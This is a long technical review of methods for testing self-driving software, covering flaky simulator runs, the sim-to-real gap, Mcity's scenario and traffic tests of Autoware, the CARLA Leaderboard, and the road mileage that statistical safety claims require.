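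This calculation shows that a safe way to drive exists, but the autopilot may not choose it. Li and colleagues need rationality and determinacy to infer from passed tests at both ends of the interval that the autopilot would pass at every speed between them. In practice, an autopilot can make a mistake at one speed that it doesn't make at higher or lower speeds. In the 2024 lane-change tests, Apollo collided only when it started at 10 m/s. A tester who had tried only 5 and 15 m/s would have seen many software failures but no collisions.

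### When the same test gives different results

Testers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Either the driving software or the simulator can cause this lack of repeatability.

In the driving software, the main causes are scheduling and random settings, both of which Li and colleagues fixed for their 2024 tests.

The simulator can behave differently between runs even if the driving software is consistent. In theory, every run is identical if the physics engine is deterministic and the tester fixes the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (parts of a program running at the same time) as reasons runs differ in practice.

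Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that a third of the driving scenarios Osikowicz and colleagues ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, and attributes this to causes such as simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the figure at 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure. The two studies used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that simulators have become less reliable.

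The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a clean dataset but risky when judging an autopilot. Small timing differences might change the verdict when a car clears a junction by a few hundredths of a second, but not when it has a full second to spare. Discarding flaky tests could therefore remove the close calls that critical-configuration testing is designed to find.

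Repeating a test is better than running it once, but it takes many runs to rule out an occasional failure. If a car crashes in 10% of runs, it has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

Flakiness also affects the comparisons described above. If a car passes a test and then fails after the tester rotates the scene, the rotation may not have caused the failure. The tester has to run both versions several times and compare how often each fails. Developers also need repeated runs when they remove cars from a failed scenario to find the cause, because the crash may disappear by chance after they remove an irrelevant car.

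*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining the results of several simulators, on the assumption that a verdict is more reliable if they agree. An earlier method, digital siblings, searches for failures separately in two simulators and combines the results afterwards. Because each search uses only one simulator's verdicts, it may spend its time refining flaky tests. Agreement between simulators is useful evidence that a failure was not caused by the timing of one program. But if the simulators disagree every time, the cause may be a consistent difference in how they model the car, and repeating the test won't resolve the disagreement.

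### Designing autopilots that are easier to test

Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate, because testing cannot otherwise provide strong enough guarantees. They put the required reliability at around one failure per 100 million hours of driving. No practical number of separate tests could demonstrate this, so each pass has to provide evidence about many other cases.

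To achieve determinacy, the proposed solution calculates each step only from the current state of the car and its surroundings, then repeats the calculation. This is reasonable, but it makes smooth braking harder to test. Constant deceleration would be easy to test, but jumping instantly from no braking to 5 m/s² would be unpleasant for passengers in a car and dangerous for those standing on a bus. Including the current deceleration in the state allows braking to build up gradually, but requires more tests.

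A neural network could meet this solution's requirement as well as handwritten code could, if it used only the current state and had no memory of earlier images or decisions. Such a network might drive worse, though, because memory helps a car keep track of a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van. Handwritten code doesn't guarantee determinacy either, as all four modular autopilots failed in acceleration.

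Rationality is harder to guarantee for learned systems, and Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how anyone could do so by design for an end-to-end autopilot. With handwritten rules, an engineer can at least inspect the condition for going. Autoware's lane-change rule requires a minimum gap, so if it accepts one gap, it must also accept any larger one at the same speeds. But that proves only that the rule is rational. Other parts of the software may also affect the decision.

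Supporters of end-to-end systems can reply that a modular autopilot may have good components that work badly together. Li and colleagues, in their study of end-to-end autopilots, acknowledge that the newer design is attractive partly because it avoids such faults and costs less to develop. Developers could also train a network on pairs of situations and penalise it for waiting or crashing in the one with more room. This would probably make irrational decisions rarer, but some could remain in situations that fall between the training examples.

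Another option is to put a simple rule between the network and the controls to keep the car from going unless the gap is large enough. Engineers could inspect that rule even if they couldn't inspect the network. The rule would not stop the network from waiting unnecessarily, and it would need accurate distances to the other cars, which an end-to-end system does not necessarily calculate. If the system doesn't, the developer would have to add a separate perception module, which would bring back part of the modular design.

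## Whether a simulated verdict holds on a real road

Almost all the verdicts described so far come from simulators, and a simulated car never behaves exactly like a real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of this difference and describes two ways it can mislead a tester. If the simulator makes driving too easy, the autopilot passes tests it would fail on a road, which gives the tester *false confidence*. A simulator that makes driving too hard causes *false alarms*, where developers look for a fault that the real car doesn't have.

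### Four differences between simulation and reality

Each difference can produce either kind of error:

| What differs | False confidence | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The software receives the position of an obstacle that real sensors would miss. | A neural network trained on real images misreads simulated ones. |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated car brakes or turns more sharply than the real one. | The simulated car brakes or turns less sharply. |
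| Other road users | They make way for the ego vehicle more readily than real drivers would. | They drive into the ego vehicle without braking. |
| Timing | The simulator waits while the software computes. | The test computer is slower than the one in the car. |

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the effect of sensors using a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of the car and tracks. The study tested two driving programs, a modular one that used lidar and a neural network that steered from camera images.

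| Driving program and track | Failed runs in simulation | Failed runs with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar program, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Same program and track, with true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Camera network, same track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The second row shows that perception caused the lidar program's failures. The simulation agreed with reality only in the three other combinations of program and track, where nothing failed in either version.

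The same study compared vehicle dynamics by sending identical steering commands to both cars. The simulated car's turning radius averaged 0.98 metres in either direction, while the real car's averaged 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The simulated car could therefore steer around an obstacle that the real one would hit.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a simulated car whose sideways acceleration spiked while its body barely rolled, apparently because the suspension was too stiff. This one modelling error could cause a safe manoeuvre to fail a test that limits sideways acceleration, and a dangerous one to pass a test for rollover.

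The clearest false alarms involving other road users are the 1,109 accidents described earlier, all caused by scripted cars that kept a constant speed. False confidence is harder to count, but one likely source is the evasive driving of the arriving Apollo car in Li and colleagues' merging scenarios.

Delays in the software usually lead to false confidence, because many simulators stop the clock while the software computes. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) measured the delay between the lidar and the collision check in a benchmark that imitates Autoware. Changing only the task scheduling cut the worst delay by 63%, to under 25 milliseconds, which implies that it had been up to about 68 milliseconds. At 80 km/h, a car travels 1.5 metres in 68 milliseconds and about half a metre in 25.

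A tester can include this delay by measuring how long the software takes at each step and adding that time to the simulation, as *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does in CARLA. Average delays are not enough, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026), because the longest ones often determine whether a racing car remains stable. Of the 179 studies in the 2026 survey that try to reduce the reality gap, only two imitate computing delays.

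### Seven simulated tests repeated on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked simulated verdicts by repeating the tests with a full-size car. They first ran Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL on a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test track in California. Apollo had to turn right at a junction where a pedestrian started to cross the road, stopped partway and then walked on.

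A Scenic program randomly set when the pedestrian started walking, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated test cases were unsafe.

From a plot of these results, Fremont and colleagues selected seven test cases to repeat with a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

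| Simulated verdict | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe test cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe test cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation's unsafe verdict held on the track in 62.5% of runs (5 of 8) and its safe verdict in 93.3% (14 of 15). The second figure is weak evidence that the simulation helped, because a car that is rarely unsafe would pass most tests however the tester chose them. The difference in how often the two groups were unsafe on the track, 5 of 8 runs against 1 of 15, is better evidence. But those eight runs come from only two test cases, each of which produced unsafe runs more than once but not every time.

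Simulation and track tests agreed less well on distances than on verdicts. In one of the clearly safe test cases, the car stayed at least 5.45 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but in one track run it came within 2.79 metres, 29 centimetres from a violation. In another test case, the minimum distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track.

Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. On a scale that combines metres and seconds, the simulated drives still differed from the real ones by an average of 0.9 to 1.4, but from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

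They also replayed the six unsafe track runs and attributed one to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. The perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second, led to the only collision. In the planning failures, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. All four autopilots in Li and colleagues' tests also got this decision wrong.

### Whether agreement has improved

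Later studies use different vehicles and measurements, so they don't show whether simulators now predict real verdicts better than in 2020. In the study most relevant to Autoware, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues drove another Lincoln MKZ around the Mcity test track among simulated cars. They gave Autoware the true positions of those cars. They report crashes consistent with their simulations, but give no count that would allow a comparison.

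Adding simulated objects to a real car's sensor data is promising. When Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco put virtual obstacles into the small car's camera images and lidar data, the number of failures matched that of the fully real runs in all six combinations of program and track. The method still requires a real car and a track, and the result may not apply to full-size vehicles.

*R-CARLA* (2025) found that simulating a small racing car's whole software pipeline, including its sensors, reduced the difference between simulated and real lap times by 69% to 92% on three tracks. But a more accurate lap time doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate safety verdict. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey report more than one type of measurement, such as vehicle dynamics together with safety outcomes, so most can't show whether making one part of a simulator more realistic also improves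 its verdicts.

### Combining a cheap simulator with an expensive one

Realistic simulators are slow, which limits how many test cases a search can try. *Multi-fidelity testing* uses a fast, simplified simulator for some test cases and a slower, more realistic one for the rest. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, describe a tool that chooses between them as follows:

1. Run a sample of test cases in both simulators and record whether the verdicts match.
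2. Train a classifier to predict the probability of a match from values such as the cars' speeds and distances.
3. Generate new test cases with a genetic algorithm.
4. Run a test case in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability is above 0.8, and otherwise in the expensive one.
5. Rerun any failure from the cheap simulator in the expensive one to confirm it.

They tested Autoware Mini, a smaller Python version of Autoware that runs on a research car at the University of Tartu. They used two simulators. CARLA, which needed more computing power, simulated lidar and detailed physics. The other supplied true positions and used a simple model of the car's movement. They also tested FrenetiX, the motion planner from RoadLogic's experiments, with another pair of simulators.

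The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search. In the third column, a model trained on earlier results replaced some of the expensive runs with predictions:

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Expensive simulator and predictions | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
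| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion found about twice as many failures as CARLA alone and needed 31% fewer CARLA runs. But collecting the classifier's training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion took 62 seconds per confirmed failure when that time was spread over six searches. For a single three-hour search, it would take about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds with CARLA alone. The method therefore saves time only if the tester reuses the classifier.

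Autoware Mini got the same verdict in both simulators in 78.5% of test cases, and FrenetiX in 62.3%. Nearly all of these were passes. Only 1.7% of all test cases failed in both simulators, and when the verdicts differed, the faster simulator had usually missed a failure. SimFusion also misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of test cases that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% failed in the slower one in the pedestrian scenario and 16% with FrenetiX.

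*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses a stricter rule, accepting a failure as valid only if it occurs in three simulators. That rule makes sense for simulators of similar quality, but requiring SimFusion's pairs to agree would discard most of the failures. The failures that SimFusion confirms are confirmed only in a compute-heavy simulator, which is CARLA or, for FrenetiX, BeamNG. The experiments did not include a real car.

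### How closely simulated crashes resemble real ones

Even a perfect simulator could give misleading results if its scenarios were unlike real traffic. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, a public dataset of Apollo's drives in LGSVL on a map of San Francisco. The real ones come from companies' reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about crashes with automated driving switched on.

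They compared five attributes:

| Attribute | Real crashes | Simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather: rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Lighting: daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Road surface: wet | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Road conditions: unusual, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |
| Collision type: rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Collision type: sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision type: with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

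About half of the simulated crashes happened in rain because DeepScenario used its two weather settings equally often. The real figures don't show that rain is harmless, since the companies may have tested mostly on dry days.

Song and colleagues also turned each distinct combination of attributes into a list of numbers and measured the distances between the lists. The mean distance from a simulated crash to the nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real crash to the nearest other real one. They conclude that the simulated crashes are similar to real ones.

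This is weak evidence of realism. The 24 distinct simulated crashes are every possible combination of two weather conditions, two lighting conditions and six collision types. Seventeen of them exactly match a real crash, which lowers the average distance. The real crashes could not exactly match each other, because Song and colleagues had removed the duplicates. The five attributes also leave out speeds, gaps and manoeuvres, which matter most in critical-configuration tests.

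Their recommendations address some of these problems. Testers should use a wider range of conditions and check that the simulator models their effects, such as how rain affects tyres and sensors. Companies should publish the conditions in which they test, so that researchers can tell whether rain makes crashes more likely. Future datasets should record the vehicles' movements and relative positions. When a simulation finds a new kind of collision, testers should try it in the field and use the results to improve the simulated scenarios.

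### What a test without sensors can show

Li and colleagues' 2024 tests bypassed the sensors, but the simulation still differs from a real road in vehicle dynamics, other road users and timing. A failure in such a test shows that the tested version of the planner chose an unsafe action even though it had correct information and a safe alternative.

The kind of mistake, pulling out just as the other car arrives, is more likely to carry over to a real road than the distance at which it happens. A short delay in the real car could move Autoware's crash at 205 metres to a different distance, so the tester should not claim that a real car would crash from exactly the same starting positions.

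A pass in simulation is evidence only that the planner can handle the situation if it receives accurate positions in time and the car responds like the simulated one. The small car's lidar program passed all eight simulated runs, but the real car failed half of its runs when it had to find the obstacles itself. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that test engineers consider some simulators adequate for testing planning but possibly unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

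A tester can make a pass more convincing, without simulating any images, by adding error to the supplied positions. Suppose the sensors place the arriving vehicle 2 metres too far away and the data is a tenth of a second old. At 80 km/h, the vehicle could then be 4.2 metres closer than the planner's data shows. The tester can repeat each successful merge with an error of that size and see whether the verdict changes.

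This would expose a planner that leaves too little margin, but not a car that fails to detect another road user, as Apollo did on the track in California. Testing for that failure requires sensor data. Track tests take a lot of labor (Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day just to set up), so it makes sense to use them for the test cases that the car only just passed.

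## Scenario verdicts compared with crash rates per mile

A list of scenario verdicts is not enough to determine a car's crash rate per mile in ordinary use. Serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate requires driving an enormous distance.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose that crashes involving a certain car kill r people per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r has to drive so far that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

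e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph.

That figure assumes a perfect record. Each death during the test adds to the distance:

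| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

It takes much further to show that a car is slightly safer than human drivers. If r_H is the human death rate and r_A the automated car's, the distance is roughly

n ≈ r_A × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (r_H − r_A))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car whose true rate is r_A an 80% chance of passing. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, r_A is 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles and the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, around 96 people would die in crashes involving the automated cars, compared with 120 for human drivers.

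Less serious events are more common, so they need fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures are:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to match human drivers | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives the distance needed to show a 20% lower death rate as 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Leaving the 0.842 out of the formula produces the smaller number, but a car that really was 20% safer would then have only an even chance of passing. The paper also criticizes such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That is a good objection when the formula is used for a handful of deaths, but it matters little when the expected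 number is close to 100.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough. However, larger safety improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same formula, showing that a car halves the death rate takes about 1.1 billion miles.

### Waymo's road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its rounded percentages and differences:

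| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |

Both rows include crashes that other drivers caused. Chance can't explain a gap this large. With three crashes recorded, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, which is 13% of the human figure. The benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of more than seven to remove the difference.

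An earlier analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The open autopilots in Li and colleagues' tests did worst at junctions, so their failures at yield signs are a poor guide to how Waymo's private software behaves.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. At the 2016 national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo has said it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would reach 1.1 billion miles in about four more years, and 11 billion in about 50.

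Results for single cities are also less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. But it expected human drivers to have only 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Average human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none, so even if Waymo had none, that would be weak evidence that it reduces serious-injury crashes.

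The human benchmark is for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't measure motorway safety. All five places also have mild winters. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it has to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them more easily than a company's private test results.

### Updates, easy miles and chosen routes

A crash rate combines results from every version of the software that drove the miles. Strictly, each new version starts with zero miles. If developers could never use results from an older version, they would have to stop improving the software to find out how safe it was.

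If Waymo replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would drive about 32 million miles and, at the current rate, have an expected 0.35 serious-injury crashes. An update that tripled that rate would raise the expected number to only about one, with a 35% chance of none. Airbag crashes are more frequent, so they would reveal the change sooner if the update affected them too. The long-term record is good evidence about how the company develops software, but weaker evidence about its latest update.

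The choice of roads can also create a difference where there is none in driving skill. In this invented example, the automated car and the human drivers are equally likely to crash on any given street:

| | Crashes per million miles | Share of human driving | Share of automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| City centre | 4 | 50% | 10% |
| **Overall rate** | | **2.5** | **1.3** |

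The automated car seems 48% safer only because it spends more time on quiet streets. Waymo (2023) wrote in its report on its first million driverless miles that a fair comparison has to account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. It also suggested counting only crashes that human drivers would typically report, because people often don't report a scraped bumper, while a robotaxi company records everything.

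Adjustments like these remove much of the problem, but a company can still avoid a difficult junction or stop the service in a storm, and a benchmark for the whole district won't reflect that. Such choices could plausibly explain a 20% difference, but probably not a 95% one.

### Mcity's scenario test of Autoware

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware Universe in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, first in separate scenarios and then in continuous traffic. The tests produced both scenario verdicts and crash rates per mile for the same software, though both bypassed perception. They published the results in 2025 and a revised version in October 2026.

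The 2025 version calls the scenario part the Driver Licensing Test, and the 2026 version calls it the Behavioral Competency Test. The test has 14 scenarios, each with dozens of test cases. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. They calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in each possible test case and compared this with human braking. They left out trivial cases and those no driver could survive, which reduces both false acceptance and false rejection.

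Each test case runs three times. A single collision in any run fails the whole scenario:

| Scenario | 2025: test cases with a collision | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Following a car | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71.2% |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 21 of 57 | 55.6% |
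| Ego vehicle turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Car turns right into the path | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Ego vehicle turns right | 11 of 37 | 32.4% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 78.8% |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Ego vehicle joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 45.9% |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
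| Traffic light changes | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios in both versions of the paper, but not the same six. It now passes the cut-in and drifting-car scenarios, and fails the left-turn and roundabout-entry scenarios. The introduction to the 2025 version says it passed eight, which contradicts the paper's results. Liu and colleagues changed some of the test cases between versions, so the differences don't necessarily come from changes in Autoware.

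The number of passes doesn't show how often Autoware crashed in each scenario. It failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs, while in the pedestrian scenario it hit someone in nearly four runs out of five. In one case from 2025, the pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, which Liu and colleagues class as low risk. Autoware braked only when it was very close, and its deceleration peaked at just 2.5 m/s².

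Some runs without a collision are not real successes. In the 153 runs of the 2026 test, Autoware never steered out of the way when an oncoming car drifted into its lane. Of the 44 runs without a collision, 24 ended while the two cars were still at least 9.8 metres apart.

In some of the scenarios it passed, Autoware drove far too cautiously. When following a car at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, and typically 8.5. Liu and colleagues treat 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal.

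Li and colleagues base their tests on the software's own braking limits, but Mcity doesn't. Liu and colleagues allow braking of up to 7.06 m/s², the limit they set for tyres on a dry road. In one of the left-turn cases from 2025, avoiding the crash required more than 4.3 m/s², but Autoware never braked harder than 3 m/s². If 3 m/s² was the software's limit, Li and colleagues' method would have excluded this case as infeasible. Their standard is useful for finding bad decisions, but Mcity's is better for judging whether a car is ready for the road, because a crash can hurt people even if the software braked as hard as its settings allowed.

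### Mcity's test in continuous traffic

In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drives laps of a route with junctions, a main road and roundabouts, in different traffic each time. Each simulated driver has a small chance of not noticing another car, a traffic light or a sign for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these chances to match crash data from Michigan, so the simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. Because the close match is partly a result of this tuning, it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically in other ways.

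At that rate, dangerous moments are rare. To produce more of them without distorting the result, the test uses *importance sampling*. At each step, it finds the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. It then gives every crash a lower weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of a lap in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, the estimate over n laps is

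crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ [crash in lap i] × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the bracket is 1 if there was a crash and 0 if not.

Suppose a driver runs a red light on one approach in 100,000 and Autoware crashes every time this happens. The test multiplies the probability by 3,000, to 3%, so 1,000 approaches produce about 30 crashes. The test gives each crash a weight of 1/3,000, so the estimated crash rate is 30 ÷ 3,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000, the same as the original rate. The real test also caps the raised probability at 10% for junctions and 1% elsewhere, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

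After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers, who crash about once every 333,000 miles. Measuring such a high rate hardly requires importance sampling, since 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about three crashes. Importance sampling would be far more useful for software that is nearly as safe as a person.

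The factor of 1,000 is imprecise. The simulator counts impacts at under 5 mph, many of which human drivers would never report. But even if people had ten times as many crashes as the data records, Autoware's crash rate would still be 100 times theirs. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out perception errors, and Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the car got stuck.

Some of Autoware's crashes were mainly other drivers' fault. In the roundabouts, for example, it had priority and didn't react to a car pushing in until that car was in its path. Blaming Autoware for such a crash in a scenario test could be a false rejection. But these crashes belong in a comparison of crash rates, because the human rate also includes drivers who were hit by someone else.

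### The fault at the roundabout

The test also exposed a fault that does not appear in the crash rate. As Autoware drove through a small roundabout, a merging car moved slightly into its lane. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, but an error followed and the car stayed stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

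Liu and colleagues argue that a scenario test would have struggled to find this fault. That is plausible, since a tester would have had to choose almost exactly the right positions without knowing that they mattered. Mcity's own scenario test could also have missed the fault because it counted only collisions as failures. It included 74 cases in which a car merged into a roundabout, and Autoware would have passed any in which it got stuck without crashing.

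A scenario test might also have found the roundabout fault if it had included a roundabout, used Li and colleagues' verdict for blocking the road, and used steps as fine as those that exposed Autoware's collision at 205 metres. With continuous traffic, nobody needs to think of the situation first. Once the fault is known, a scenario is the better way to check that it stays fixed.

In another case, Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the middle of the junction to give way to a car on the side road that had a red light. Autoware's prediction module did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual.

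Mcity also tried the scenario test on a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten test cases, five with a car turning left and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Even if these were a random sample of such situations, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### The CARLA Leaderboard and critical scenarios

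CARLA's Leaderboard also tests whole drives, but gives a score instead of a crash rate. Li and colleagues tested the end-to-end autopilots InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive both on the Leaderboard and with CCTest, their critical-configuration tool.

The Leaderboard puts 100 to 200 background cars on the map and adds special situations along the route, such as a pedestrian stepping out or cross-traffic entering on red. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every incident:

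| Incident | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8. A car that drives 40% of the route without incident and then stops for good scores 40. The score mixes safety with progress, and a reader can't separate them without the figures for route completion and infractions.

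Li and colleagues used four sets of routes:

| Routes | InterFuser | Transfuser | MILE | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 57.6 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Longest6 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| NEAT | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| LangAuto | 76.9 | 73.7 | 57.0 | 31.3 |

The same program can score 10.0 or 65.9 depending on the routes, so a score means little without them. The order of the programs is more stable, but it doesn't match their responsibility for crashes. Transfuser came second everywhere, yet it was at fault in 37 accidents in ordinary traffic, while each of the others was at fault in 14. (LMDrive's count is flattering, because it often left its route early and so drove less.)

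Background cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, and the Leaderboard deducted points for those 25 as well. It also penalised collisions in the special situations without checking whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them. In one type of special situation, a cyclist crosses at a constant 10 m/s and can ride into the side of the ego vehicle.

CCTest found merging accidents for all four programs. The Leaderboard found none for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, because it rarely created merges with tight timing. Li and colleagues conclude that CCTest is much more effective at finding accidents in critical situations.

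The Leaderboard was better at exposing a more basic fault, which was running red lights. MILE ran 1.71 per kilometre on the Town05 Long routes. Yet InterFuser and MILE passed most of CCTest's traffic-light scenarios, in which a car that ignores the yellow light can often clear the junction in time. When Li and colleagues then tried a steady red light, both systems drove through it, so they had passed the earlier scenarios by ignoring the lights. CCTest was designed partly to avoid such false acceptances.

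### What each kind of evidence can show

For each type of situation, the number of crashes per mile is the number of times the situation occurs per mile multiplied by the chance of a crash when it does. Traffic data provide information about how often the situation occurs, and scenario tests provide information about the chance of a crash.

Suppose a car driven by Autoware joins a fast road from a standstill once every 10 miles. If the next car is at a distance that leads to a collision in 1% of those cases, this fault alone causes a crash every 1,000 miles. That share would have to fall to 0.003% for crashes from this fault to match the human rate for all crashes. Li and colleagues' tests show that such distances exist, but nobody has measured how often they occur in real traffic.

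| Evidence | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scenarios | A specific, avoidable mistake and the distances that trigger it | How often those distances occur |
| Mcity's 14 scenarios | Whether the software copes with common conflicts that a person could survive | How it handles anything outside the 14 |
| Leaderboard score | Basic faults on a long drive, such as running red lights | Which crashes were avoidable |
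| Crash rate in simulated traffic | Roughly how dangerous the software is before it goes on a road | Whether real drivers and sensors would change the result |
| Crash rate on real roads | The harm done in the places where the cars drove | The causes, the rate of very rare events and the safety of the next version |

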